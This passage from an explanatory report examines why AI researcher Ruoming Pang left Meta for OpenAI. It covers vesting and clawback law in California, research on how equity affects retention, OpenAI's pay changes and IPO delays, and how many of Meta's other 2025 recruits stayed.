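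Private shares are harder to sell than Meta's, which complicates the comparison. If the engineer values each dollar of private stock at 80 cents, a private rival needs about $175 million of it to replace $140.2 million of Meta stock. She may accept much less stock if she expects the private company to grow faster than Meta. Kahn and Goldman reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both discussed possibly listing their shares within a year or two, which would make the stock easier to sell.

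A former OpenAI researcher also told Kahn and Goldman that some people at Thinking Machines were getting "insane packages to return to OpenAI", which is some evidence that labs were willing to pay a lot. But this is one unnamed person's account of other people's pay, and it concerns a startup whose shares nobody could easily sell. OpenAI's terms for Pang are not public.

The same article reports that Google and Meta had given AI researchers large equity packages with accelerated vesting, which sometimes let them turn the stock into cash within months. Accelerated vesting makes Meta's offers more attractive to recruits, but it also reduces what they give up by leaving, because the next employer doesn't have to replace shares that have already vested.

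### What California law allows

If California law governed his contract, Meta could not simply have forbidden Pang to join a competitor. Meta, Apple and OpenAI all have their headquarters in the state. California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids any contract that keeps a person out of a lawful line of work. It requires courts to read this rule broadly and to void non-compete clauses in employment contracts "no matter how narrowly tailored", unless they fit one of a few exceptions in the same chapter.

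That wording dates from an amendment in force since January 2024, but the legislature described it as a statement of existing law, citing a 2008 decision of the state's supreme court, *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*. The ban was therefore well established when Pang signed. It lets a departing employee work for a rival, but doesn't allow him to take confidential documents or code.

Employers typically attach clawbacks to signing bonuses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Claws Back* (2025), a law firm's guide to the new rules. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) restricts clawbacks in contracts made on or after 1 January 2026. It bans terms that require workers to pay their employer a debt when the job ends or that impose a penalty, fee or cost on them for leaving.

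The law makes an exception for a bonus paid at the outset of employment that isn't tied to specific job performance. The employer may ask for it back only if it meets five conditions:

- The repayment terms are in a separate agreement from the main employment contract.
- The employer tells the recruit that they may consult a lawyer, and gives them at least five business days to do so.
- The repayment carries no interest and shrinks in proportion to the time served, over a period of no more than two years.
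- The recruit can choose to receive the bonus at the end of that period instead, with no duty to repay.
- The recruit left by choice, or the employer dismissed them for misconduct.

An employer that breaks the rules owes each worker their actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus reasonable legal fees.

The date of the invented engineer's contract could change what she owes by $3.5 million. Suppose her $12 million signing bonus has a two-year retention period, the longest AB 692 allows. If she resigns after seven months, 17 of the 24 months remain, so she owes that share of the bonus, or $8.5 million. AB 692 would not prevent a contract from July 2025 from requiring her to repay the whole $12 million.

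Pang's contract falls under the older rules, unless he signed a new one in 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 692 (Kalra)* (2025) lists a hearing date of 15 July 2025, so the bill was still before a committee about a week after news of his hiring. The governor approved it that October. It is unknown whether Pang had to repay anything, because no published account of his package specifies whether it included a clawback.

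His OpenAI contract, by contrast, probably does fall under AB 692, since he joined in February 2026. If OpenAI paid him a large cash bonus to replace his Meta stock, it could reclaim only a shrinking part of the bonus, and only for two years. That gives Californian employers a reason to compensate recruits with unvested stock instead. The law's text doesn't mention unvested shares, and forfeiting shares that an employee never owned is different from owing money, so ordinary vesting probably remains lawful.

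### What research says about deferred pay

A change in American accounting rules provides the clearest test of whether unvested stock keeps people in their jobs. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) studied what happened when companies suddenly removed the waiting period on their executives' options.

A rule adopted in December 2004 required companies to count stock options as an expense, including unvested options from earlier years. Companies could avoid the charge on the older options by letting them vest immediately, and 723 did. On average, this brought vesting forward by 19 months and let a departing chief executive keep an extra $0.8 million in options, about as much as a year's equity pay.

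Companies whose executives were already about to leave might have been more willing to speed up vesting, so simply comparing these companies with others could mislead. The researchers instead used the dates on which companies' financial years ended, which companies had set long before for unrelated reasons. Companies with years ending between June and December had to act in 2005, while those with years ending between January and May could wait until 2006. Departures rose in the first group after 2005 and in the second group a year later.

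When the share of options that vested early rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differed), the rate of voluntary departures among chief executives rose from 5% to 21.2%. Among a wider group of top executives, turnover rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. Companies that lost people then raised the pay of their remaining executives by 11% on average, compared with similar companies that had lost nobody.

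A 2015 draft of the same paper put the rise for chief executives at 6% to 19%. In it, Jochem and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found no link between unvested equity and departures. They thought those studies might have missed the effect because companies lengthen vesting periods in boom years, when executives also get more outside offers. They warned that their own estimate applies to companies whose decision depended on the timing of the rule, and may not hold for others.

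Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, studied option grants to ordinary staff, whose work barely affects the share price. They combined a survey of option packages for middle managers, financial filings from a random sample of 1,000 listed companies, and government data on 1,437 workplaces. They calculated what would have to be true for each of three theories to explain grants of the observed size.

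The theory that options make people work harder fitted badly. Employees dislike having their pay depend on one company's shares, and the extra pay needed to compensate them for that risk was several orders of magnitude larger than the pay needed to compensate them for the extra effort. The other two theories fitted better. One is that options attract optimists. Somewhat risk-averse employees who expected the shares to rise about 25% a year would prefer the observed packages to cash that cost the company the same. The other is that options help retain employees. If market salaries for middle managers moved by $5,000 to $20,000 within a few years, options could be a cheaper way to keep people than constantly adjusting their wages.

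According to Oyer and Schaefer, options retain people best when the share price and outside offers rise and fall together, because unvested stock then gains value just as rivals start to pay more. In early 2026, however, Meta's shares were 11% below their July price, while rival labs were reportedly still making very large offers. A company in that position has to grant more stock or accept that leaving now costs employees less.

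Companies seem to use equity to retain people when the law doesn't stop them from leaving. Erik Lie and Tingting Que, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020), describe a study of American states between 1992 and 2005. Courts in some states adopted a doctrine that can stop people from joining a rival if the new job would inevitably lead them to disclose trade secrets, and companies there cut their option grants. Grants rose again when Florida, Michigan and Texas later rejected the doctrine.

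The effect was stronger at companies that spent heavily on research and, for ordinary employees, it was also stronger when rivals were nearby. Meta meets both conditions. But the study measured what companies did, not whether the extra options kept anyone from leaving.

Other work suggests that deferred pay mostly changes when people leave. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, studied workplaces whose companies had made large option grants to ordinary staff. Over the first three years, turnover fell by about 2% of the workforce a year, against a typical rate of around 20%. In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, turnover rose and reversed 87% of the fall. Turnover fell initially only where the shares had done well since the grant.

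*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) uses data on individual employees and finds that the rate at which option holders quit rose by 88% to 239% shortly after a vesting date. It estimates that the options had delayed these departures by three to five months. Senior people also wait for stock to vest. According to the 2015 draft by Jochem and colleagues, Angela Ahrendts, chief executive of the fashion company Burberry, announced in 2013 that she was leaving for Apple but stayed for almost a year, until a stock grant worth £8 million had vested.

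### Do the findings apply to AI researchers?

Executives are more likely to leave when leaving costs them less, and the same is probably true of AI researchers. Researchers also lose unvested stock when they leave, and the studies of ordinary employees show the same pattern. If Meta let a large part of its recruits' stock vest in the first months, it should have expected more of them to leave early than under a slower schedule.

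The size of the effect is much less certain. The chief executives in the study could take an extra $0.8 million with them, while the hypothetical engineer forfeits well over a hundred times as much if her pay vests evenly. That should make her harder to hire away, but her potential employers also have far larger budgets. An AI lab can also create a post for a researcher it wants, whereas a chief executive who wants a similar job has to wait for one of a few posts to open. Make-whole awards are therefore likely to matter more for researchers, and deferred pay may do less to keep them than its size suggests.

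Money may also matter less to someone who already has a lot of it. A person who has received $20 million can afford to choose a job for the work, and another $20 million would change their life less than the first did. None of these studies tested people with nine-figure packages.

The cost to the employer is harder still to compare. Jochem and colleagues found that companies' shares fell by 1.5% around the announcement that a chief executive was leaving. At Meta's July 2025 market value of $1.81 trillion, the same fall would have been about $27 billion, an implausible loss from the departure of one infrastructure manager. Meta's shares rose 2.3% on 25 February 2026, the day The Information reported Pang's move to OpenAI, but we can't tell from one day's share price what losing one engineer cost a company of Meta's size.

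A departure can also weaken the position of the people who stay. In *Worker Runs*, Hoffmann and Vladimirov (2025) model companies whose skilled workers are hard to replace, where each exit worsens the company's prospects and gives the next person more reason to leave. Their remedy combines fixed wages with pay that grows for those who stay when others leave, such as vesting equity or a shared bonus pool.

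This works in a small company, where one person's forfeited shares noticeably increase everyone else's stake. It would do almost nothing at Meta, because the $157.5 million that the hypothetical engineer leaves behind is less than a hundredth of one percent of the company's value. To get the same effect, Meta would need a bonus pool for the research team alone, in which a departing member's share went to those who stayed.

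## What is known about why Pang left?

Pang doesn't appear to have publicly discussed why he left Meta. Almost everything known about his exit comes from one article The Information published on 25 February 2026, and from other outlets' summaries of it.

### What The Information reported

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to The Information that the company had hired Pang. Reuters reported that he had left Meta the week before, after OpenAI had recruited him aggressively for several months. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment. If "several months" means at least three, OpenAI began pursuing him before the end of 2025, when he had been at Meta for less than six months.

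Reuters attributes the news of the hire to the spokesperson, but it is unclear who described the long pursuit. That description suits both companies because it makes OpenAI look able to get the people it wants and lets Meta blame a persistent rival instead of its own working conditions.

Before he left, Pang reportedly assured colleagues that he was happy at Meta and that the company's infrastructure was in good shape. Outlook Business paraphrases these remarks without saying when he made them or how many people heard them. If he made them in October, he may simply have changed his mind later, but if he made them in his last week, they could have been a courtesy to the people he was leaving.

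### His role at OpenAI

Business Today (2026) noted that OpenAI had not formally announced the hire or Pang's role by 26 February. Observer found that the company had not disclosed his title, duties or pay.

The most recent description of Pang's job is in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, published in April 2026 or later by CRN, a trade magazine for technology resellers. It lists him as "AI Model Leader, Technical Staff", notes that he has no official title, and describes his work as foundation models and superintelligence research.

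CRN's report is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may have presented a guess as fact. Observer had written in February that people widely expected Pang to work on the same two things. CRN also wrongly calls him the former head of MSL, a post that Alexandr Wang held. There is no sign that Pang has since left OpenAI, but he has no public title and could have left without much notice.

### A better offer

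Pang spent about 15 years at Google and about four at Apple before joining Meta, which he left after seven months. Leaving so soon was out of character, so something unusual probably drew him away or pushed him out.

Pang may have left for money, the most obvious reason, but nobody has reported OpenAI's terms. If money was the reason, OpenAI must have offered him about as much as he expected to earn by staying at Meta, or more. Observer reasoned that "the package is likely substantial" because OpenAI had courted him for months. That inference is sensible, but it isn't separate evidence about his pay.

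OpenAI employees receive about $1.5 million a year in salary and equity, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by Observer. Pang's Meta package was worth roughly 22 times as much a year if it ran for six years, or 33 times if it ran for four. Unless he expected to collect only a small part of the Meta money, he either took a very large pay cut or got far more than a typical OpenAI employee.

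The first is much more likely. OpenAI was already competing on pay, and *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that OpenAI began raising compensation in 2025 after losing valued employees to Meta. But those raises were meant to retain employees, so they don't show what OpenAI offered an outsider.

Pang's earlier move from Apple to Meta is weak evidence of how much money influences him. Meta made him a lucrative offer, but Apple was also considering replacing his team's models with a competitor's, which gave him another reason to leave.

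If Pang's contract had a one-year cliff, he left about five months before any of his stock would have vested. Most people would do that only if their new employer covered the loss. But he may have had no cliff, or much of his stock may have vested early, in which case leaving in February would have cost him much less.

Even a generous offer from OpenAI may not fully explain why Pang left. If OpenAI paid just enough to replace what he forfeited at Meta, he could afford to leave but would still have needed another reason to do so.

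### OpenAI's shares

Pang might have accepted a package worth less on paper if he expected OpenAI's shares to rise faster than Meta's. This could be the main reason he left only if OpenAI paid him largely in equity and he was more optimistic about OpenAI than about Meta, and neither is known.

It is plausible that Pang expected OpenAI stock to gain more than Meta's. Meta's share price had fallen about 11% since the news of his hiring, and OpenAI had reportedly discussed listing its shares within a year or two. Meta was worth $1.81 trillion when it hired him, so it would have had to add another $1.81 trillion for his stock to double. OpenAI was worth less, so it could double in value by adding less. But a smaller company doesn't necessarily grow faster, and OpenAI's private shares were harder to sell than Meta's.

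Some people who knew OpenAI well left it for Meta. Luke Metz rejoined OpenAI earlier in 2026, then moved to MSL in August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Metz may have had reasons unrelated to money, and his view of OpenAI's shares in August is weak evidence of Pang's view in February. But his move does show that the prospect of growth at OpenAI was not enough to keep everyone there.

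### OpenAI's models and research

Pang led a team that built models at Apple, then oversaw infrastructure at Meta. If CRN is right about his new job, he went back to working on models. He might have been happy at Meta, as he said, and still left because he preferred that work.

The change may have been smaller than these job descriptions suggest. Wallstreetcn describes Pang's job at Meta as leading research on MSL's next generation of AI, including language models with hundreds of billions of parameters and the software for training them across many machines. If that is accurate, he was already working closely with the models and would have had less reason to leave Meta for that kind of work.

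He may also have thought that OpenAI's research was better. When he left in February 2026, OpenAI had ChatGPT, while MSL had yet to release a model. Its first, Muse Spark, came out in April. *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 about a later departure, describes the launch.

No report gives Pang's opinion of Meta's or OpenAI's models. He probably knew more about Muse Spark than the public did, so leaving shortly before its release might mean he had a low opinion of it. But he could also have thought it would do well and still preferred OpenAI.

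OpenAI's computing systems may have attracted Pang, but Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) reported in April that three leaders of OpenAI's computing effort were moving to Meta. One of them, Peter Hoeschele, had played a critical role in Stargate, OpenAI's project to set up hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of data centre capacity. Another had worked on computing strategy and business development. Their jobs seem to have involved securing capacity more than writing training software, so they are only loosely comparable to Pang.

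The best evidence that Pang preferred OpenAI for reasons other than money is that he chose it when several companies could have afforded him. That evidence is strong only if other companies also made him offers, and nobody has reported any.

### Meta's management and culture

Some people on social media blamed Pang's departure on a "toxic culture" at Meta, but this is speculation, and no named colleague of his has supported it. If he was unhappy with the company or its leaders, one would expect reports of a dispute, a complaint, or a wish to leave before OpenAI contacted him, but none has appeared.

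Explanations of Pang's departure usually rely on evidence about other people. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, publicly criticised Wang's lack of experience with AI research, according to Observer. Pang worked in Wang's division and might have agreed, but there is no record of his view.

The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) reports that two other researchers, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI after less than a month at MSL. The Decoder thought these exits raised doubts about whether the lab's working environment was as attractive as its pay. Observer reported that Verma backed out before joining Meta, in which case his decision is not evidence of what working there was like.

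Pang's exit was one of several. Mat Velloso, who led product development for MSL's developer platforms and, like Pang, had joined in July 2025, announced his departure at about the same time. Russ Salakhutdinov, a vice president of generative AI research, followed on about 25 February after two years at Meta, according to Wallstreetcn. Several people might leave at once because they share a grievance or because rivals are recruiting heavily.

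Pang's reported remark that he was happy counts against all this. It is the only evidence about his own mood, but people who are leaving have good reasons to be polite. Few companies do this kind of work, and he may want to hire former colleagues or return one day. If he was already talking to OpenAI, saying he was happy would also have kept his managers from suspecting it.

A later exit shows how little such remarks reveal. 智东西 reports that when the researcher Jiahui Yu left MSL in August 2026, he wrote that he wanted to devote himself to a neglected problem vital to humanity's future. He may have been sincere, but someone with many complaints could have written the same message.

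Pang's praise of the infrastructure needs a further discount, because infrastructure was his own responsibility. He was partly praising his own team's work.

Still, if Pang had been unhappy, he could have said nothing instead of saying he was content. OpenAI also took several months to persuade him, which would probably not have been necessary if he had badly wanted to leave. However, he might have become unhappy during those months, or spent them negotiating.

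### A finished job

Pang's remark about infrastructure suggests another possibility. Perhaps Meta hired him to repair its training systems, and he wanted a new problem once he had finished.

*AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch had been putting off his departure until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and AI assistant. Pang, by contrast, left in February, before Muse Spark was released in April. He may still have finished his share of that model, since training systems have to work before a model can be trained, and an infrastructure manager's part is therefore largely over before the public sees it.

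They are not evidence that he thought so. "In good shape" does not mean finished, and Meta still had plenty of work for an infrastructure expert. Its engineers reported in 2026 that a training run on 98,000 GPUs lost a fifth of its time even with their improved method. Meta was also still building data centres, and larger clusters fail in new ways. The pay package was spread over several years, which suggests that Meta, at least, expected the job to last longer than seven months.

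Finishing the job also doesn't explain why OpenAI had to pursue him for so long, but it could have made his decision to leave easier. He could have left without feeling that he was abandoning a team in trouble, and his remark to his colleagues would then have been a way of telling them so.

### Which explanation fits best?

A strong offer from OpenAI is the explanation that best fits the known facts. OpenAI's months of recruitment are the only reported cause of his exit that concerns Pang himself, and he would probably have lost a huge amount of money by accepting an ordinary offer. The pay, the job and the prospect of growth may all have persuaded him, but nothing published shows how much each mattered.

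Pang may have left because he was dissatisfied with Meta, but there is little evidence for this. All of it comes from other people's departures, and the one thing Pang reportedly said on the subject suggests otherwise. The idea that he saw the job as finished relies on a generous reading of a single paraphrased remark.

The terms of his OpenAI contract would help narrow down the remaining explanations. If it pays much less than he gave up at Meta, even allowing for growth in the shares, then the work or some private unhappiness would be the better explanation. If it pays far more, there would be less need to look for another reason.

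## How did hiring Pang fit OpenAI's recruiting?

Eight months before it hired Pang, OpenAI was losing researchers to Meta. Quartz reported that four senior researchers left for Meta's new lab within a week in late June 2025, and by July eWeek counted at least nine OpenAI employees who had gone. OpenAI responded by changing how it paid people, and some of those changes made it easier to hire someone in Pang's position.

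### The two memos

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo on the last weekend of June that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He wrote that he and Altman were talking "around the clock" to people with offers from Meta, and that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp". Wired obtained the memo, and The Decoder reported on it in *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*.

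Chen also said there were limits, and that he wouldn't keep people by being unfair to others. If OpenAI had matched a $100 million offer to one researcher, equally good colleagues who had never talked to Meta would have seen that they earned less because they had stayed loyal.

In his own message that Monday, Altman called Meta's behaviour "somewhat distasteful", Quartz reported. Futurism's *Leaky Ship* quotes him as saying that Meta had hired "a few great people" but had missed its first choices, and that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". He also claimed to have lost track of how many OpenAI people Meta had tried to recruit as chief scientist. Less than four weeks later, Meta gave that post to Shengjia Zhao, who had just left OpenAI.

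In the same message, Altman said that OpenAI was reviewing pay for its whole research organisation. eWeek mocked this as a double standard that treated Meta's money as mercenary and OpenAI's as part of its mission. But OpenAI can consistently appeal to its mission and also raise pay. A researcher who believes in the mission will turn down a somewhat better offer elsewhere, but may not turn down one worth ten times as much. That belief reduces the amount OpenAI has to pay, but Meta's offers had just raised it a great deal.

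### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI was already loosening its terms in April 2025, when it cut its vesting cliff from the industry-standard 12 months to six (Nusca, 2025). Zuckerberg's recruiting drive didn't start until June, so Meta can't have been the only reason for OpenAI's changes.

The bonuses came in August, just before GPT-5 launched. About 1,000 employees, a third of the full-time staff, received special awards, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*. Top researchers were to get "mid-single-digit millions" of dollars each and engineers hundreds of thousands. OpenAI would pay in quarterly instalments over two years, in cash, shares or both, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *OpenAI to pay multi-million dollar bonuses to individual employees*.

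The instalments were presumably meant to keep people. On a $5 million award, each of the eight payments would be $625,000, so a researcher who left after a year would miss $2.5 million, assuming that payments stop when someone leaves. That is enough to matter against a competitor's ordinary offer, but it wouldn't keep anyone Meta was offering up to $100 million in the first year. The awards make more sense as a way to keep the many employees to whom Meta might offer less.

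In December OpenAI dropped the six-month cliff too. Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, told staff that this would encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). With a cliff, someone whose ambitious project fails might lose their job before receiving any shares. Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer. In *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025), Peter Walker of Carta, which manages startups' share records, called OpenAI's decision a dramatic change designed to win the talent war, but doubted that most startups would copy it.

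Suppose a recruit's shares are worth $1.5 million a year and vest monthly. If she leaves after five months, she gets nothing under the old 12-month cliff or the six-month one, but $625,000 under the new policy.

Pang joined about two months after OpenAI removed its vesting cliff. He had just forfeited a large Meta award, so with a cliff he could have lost out twice within a year if the new job went badly. Someone as senior as Pang could probably have negotiated the cliff away, so the new policy probably mattered more to less famous recruits.

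The change also cost OpenAI some protection against people leaving in their first months.

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). That was 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies around the time they went public. Fore and *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*, from NCEO, an American non-profit that studies employee ownership, both describe the figure as stock alone, although Observer had described it as salary and equity combined.

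The $1.5 million average doesn't indicate what OpenAI offered Pang. A few enormous grants can raise an average, so the typical OpenAI employee may well have received less, and the most sought-after researchers much more.

The total, about $6 billion, equaled 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, which implies revenue of about $13 billion. Few companies could pay that in cash, but OpenAI paid in shares, and at its reported valuation in February 2026, $6 billion was only about 0.7% of the company. The Israeli business site CTech calls the effect on other shareholders "substantial dilution", meaning that each new share leaves the existing ones with a smaller part of the company. Investors will accept this while they expect the company to keep growing. OpenAI's ability to recruit therefore depends on its valuation in a way that Meta's doesn't, since Meta could pay for talent from its large advertising business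 if its shares fell.

### How OpenAI shares become money

OpenAI's employees have two main ways to get cash for their vested shares. One is a tender offer, in which the company lets investors buy shares from staff at an agreed price and usually decides who may sell, how much and when. The other is a stock market listing, after which employees typically have to wait some months before they can sell.

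When Pang joined, OpenAI was reportedly valued at $830 billion and planning to list later in 2026, according to Fore. That valuation was less than half of Meta's when Meta hired him. Recruits could hope that the shares would rise and that they could sell them within a year or so.

The listing then slipped several times:

- **June 2026:** OpenAI was considering a delay to 2027 because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported.
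- **August 2026:** Finance chief Sarah Friar told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. By then Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.
- **September 2026:** Altman ruled out 2026. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quotes him as calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of "everything happening with safety".
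- **December 2026:** OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Altman's explanation may be sincere, but investors were also becoming more cautious. In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By November it was seeking at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had secured about $11 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

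Even at the lower valuation of $1.25 trillion, a recruit who joined in February and received $10 million in shares at $830 billion would have about $15 million, less a little for the new shares OpenAI issued in between. But the round was still open on 1 December, so OpenAI only hoped to get that price. The recruit would also have had to wait for a tender offer to turn any of the shares into cash.

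The delay affects new recruits and existing staff differently. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they list, hoping to gain from the listing. OpenAI can still offer them that in December 2026, but Anthropic no longer can because it went public in the autumn. OpenAI employees who had counted on selling in 2026 have to wait longer, while Anthropic's shares, like Meta's, now trade daily.

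### Pang and the other hires

OpenAI's best-known hires of 2026 came from three companies.

| Recruit | Came from | When | Had worked at OpenAI before? | Reported role at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barret Zoph | Thinking Machines Lab | January | Yes | Reports to Simo |
| Luke Metz | Thinking Machines Lab | January | Yes | Reports to Zoph |
| Sam Schoenholz | Thinking Machines Lab | January | Yes | Reports to Zoph |
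| Ruoming Pang | Meta | February | No | No official title; CRN lists models and superintelligence research |
| Noam Shazeer | Google | Summer | No | Not reported |
| Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines Lab | Summer | Yes | AI that helps to improve later AI |

Four of the six were returning to OpenAI and already knew the company and many of its people, so it had less to prove to them. Thinking Machines was also an easy place to recruit from. Startups like it are often short of chips. They also can't match the cash that large companies pay and can offer only shares that might be worth nothing, as Kahn and Goldman explain. Thinking Machines had released only one product by January, and some of its staff were frustrated that they didn't know its product direction.

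Hardly any of this applied to Meta, and Pang had never worked at OpenAI. His hire is therefore better evidence than the January hires that OpenAI could attract people, although the attraction may have been mostly money.

Shazeer's move is the closest comparison. He is one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and he also left a rich company with its own chips. Two such hires within a few months suggest that OpenAI could compete for people even when their employers had ample money and computing power.

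Weng said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job, and days later The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios. She was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year.

OpenAI may sometimes hire to hurt a competitor as well as to help itself. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo had seen a chance to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising, because investors dislike seeing founders leave. Kahn and Goldman note, as possible support, that the three January recruits would report to Simo, who leads products, rather than to Chen, who leads research. They add that the three may simply have wanted to build products. Disrupting fundraising is a poor explanation for hiring Pang, because Meta pays for its AI out of its own profits and doesn't have to reassure venture capitalists.

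Pang would have found many former colleagues at OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, according to Axios. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. Axios doesn't connect Pang with the case, and he had left Apple months before he joined OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI would want an infrastructure leader

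AI labs use the same chips to run experiments, train new models, and answer users' requests. The leading labs often complain that they don't have enough capacity for all three, according to Kahn and Goldman. New data centres take years to build, but better software can get more work out of a lab's existing chips much sooner.

Meta's likely financial reason for hiring Pang therefore applies to OpenAI too. If a company spends $20 billion a year on computing, for example, a 5% gain in productivity is worth $1 billion, though no one knows how much Pang could raise productivity.

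Business demand for OpenAI's models was rising quickly around the time it hired Pang. *OpenAI刹车，Meta狂飙* ("OpenAI brakes, Meta races ahead"), a column by a pseudonymous contributor to the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reports that OpenAI's business customers went from using 6 billion tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in March 2026. The column gives no sources for these numbers, so they are only a rough guide. It also says that OpenAI dropped Sora, its video generator, and gave the computing power to its next large model.

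Pang's experience at Apple with running software on different kinds of chips may have been a more specific reason to hire him. OpenAI was building its own data centres and renting capacity from large cloud companies, which don't all use the same chips. Software written for one kind of chip often runs badly on another, or doesn't run at all, and Pang's team had already dealt with that problem when it built AXLearn.

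This is still an inference from his career. If CRN's description of his job is right, OpenAI wanted him to lead work on models, and his infrastructure experience was a useful extra.

### Was OpenAI winning?

In June 2025, Chen compared Meta to a burglar. By February 2026, OpenAI had hired away Pang, one of Meta's most expensive recruits, which could be read as a reversal of the two companies' positions.

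Named commentators have mostly discussed the wider market or Meta's troubles, and have said little about what hiring Pang meant for OpenAI. Axios, which doesn't mention him, concluded that AI companies can buy someone's time but have much more trouble winning their loyalty. An unnamed recruiter of technology executives told Axios that people move partly for money and partly out of "some ego about changing the world". Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, described clients who are doing very well but worry that it won't last. Some researchers fear that AI will soon do more of their work, which gives them a reason to take the best offer while they can.

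If they are right, researchers who join OpenAI for money or influence may leave for the same reasons, and Luke Metz soon did. He returned to OpenAI in mid-January 2026 and started at Meta in the last week of August, a little over seven months later. Pang spent about as long at Meta. Fried reports that Metz answers to Alexandr Wang there. The move to Meta was Metz's third since 2024, when he first left OpenAI for Thinking Machines.

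OpenAI's retention measures did little to hold someone like Metz. He was at Thinking Machines in August 2025, so he would have missed the special bonuses. He came back after OpenAI had abolished its vesting cliff, so under the standard policy he could leave after seven months with seven months' worth of shares. Abolishing the cliff made it less risky for people to join and try things, but it also made leaving easier. Metz's contract may have had different terms, and he may have left for reasons unrelated to pay.

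The evidence on OpenAI's more senior staff is weaker. TMTPost reports that three executives, whom it doesn't name, announced their departures on one day in late September. It says this brought the year's total to 12 well-known executives and team leaders, and that only two of OpenAI's 11 co-founders remained. It also says OpenAI confirmed that day that it wouldn't go public in 2026, though Altman had already told Fortune this more than two weeks earlier. The column suggests that OpenAI was losing senior people, but the exact count needs a better source.

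Even an accurate count wouldn't give a retention rate. Twelve people are only 0.3% of a workforce of 4,000, but they might be a large part of the group that runs the company's most important projects. Reporters also write about famous people who move, but rarely about those who turn down an offer. The same bias makes Meta's losses look worse, so it would be unfair to excuse OpenAI's departures on these grounds and still judge Meta by Pang's.

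The moves rule out the simplest version of Altman's slogan. OpenAI spent the equivalent of nearly half its revenue on stock for employees, hired a man who had recently accepted one of Meta's largest known packages, and then lost a returning researcher to Meta. OpenAI's mission may still have helped it keep many employees who didn't make the news. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that new recruits are joining his company for the money.

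Assuming Pang had not left OpenAI, he had worked there for seven months by late September 2026, and by December he had worked there longer than at Meta.

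## Did the packages keep Meta's other highly paid researchers?

Most of the researchers Meta hired for MSL in the summer of 2025 appear to have stayed. Zuckerberg named eleven of them in his memo of 30 June 2025, and by early December 2026 only one of the eleven, Jiahui Yu, was reported to have left. But two of the three recruits whose pay offers drew the most attention have left, Pang after about seven months and Andrew Tulloch after eleven. The third, Matt Deitke, still seems to be at Meta.

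### The recruits of 2025

The memo is a fairer place to start than news reports, which favour departures, because Zuckerberg chose the names before anyone knew who would leave. In the text that Fortune printed, seven of the eleven people it named came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, and one each from Anthropic and the startup Sesame. Gurman and Wagner reported in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (2025) that four of the OpenAI group signed on 27 June.

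Pang, Deitke and Tulloch bring the list to fourteen. The press published figures for Meta's offers to all three before any of them left, so their inclusion also has nothing to do with how long they stayed. Tulloch's destination is the least certain entry. TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* cites a Wall Street Journal report that he is joining Anthropic.

The last six people in the table became known in other ways. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), a review of MSL's first year by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung and Zhiqing Sun among the lab's notable hires. Ethan Knight, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal are known mainly because they left or never started. The counts below therefore use only the first fourteen people.

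| Recruit | Reported package | Joined | Left | Went to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | Unknown | June 2025 | None known | | Fortune |
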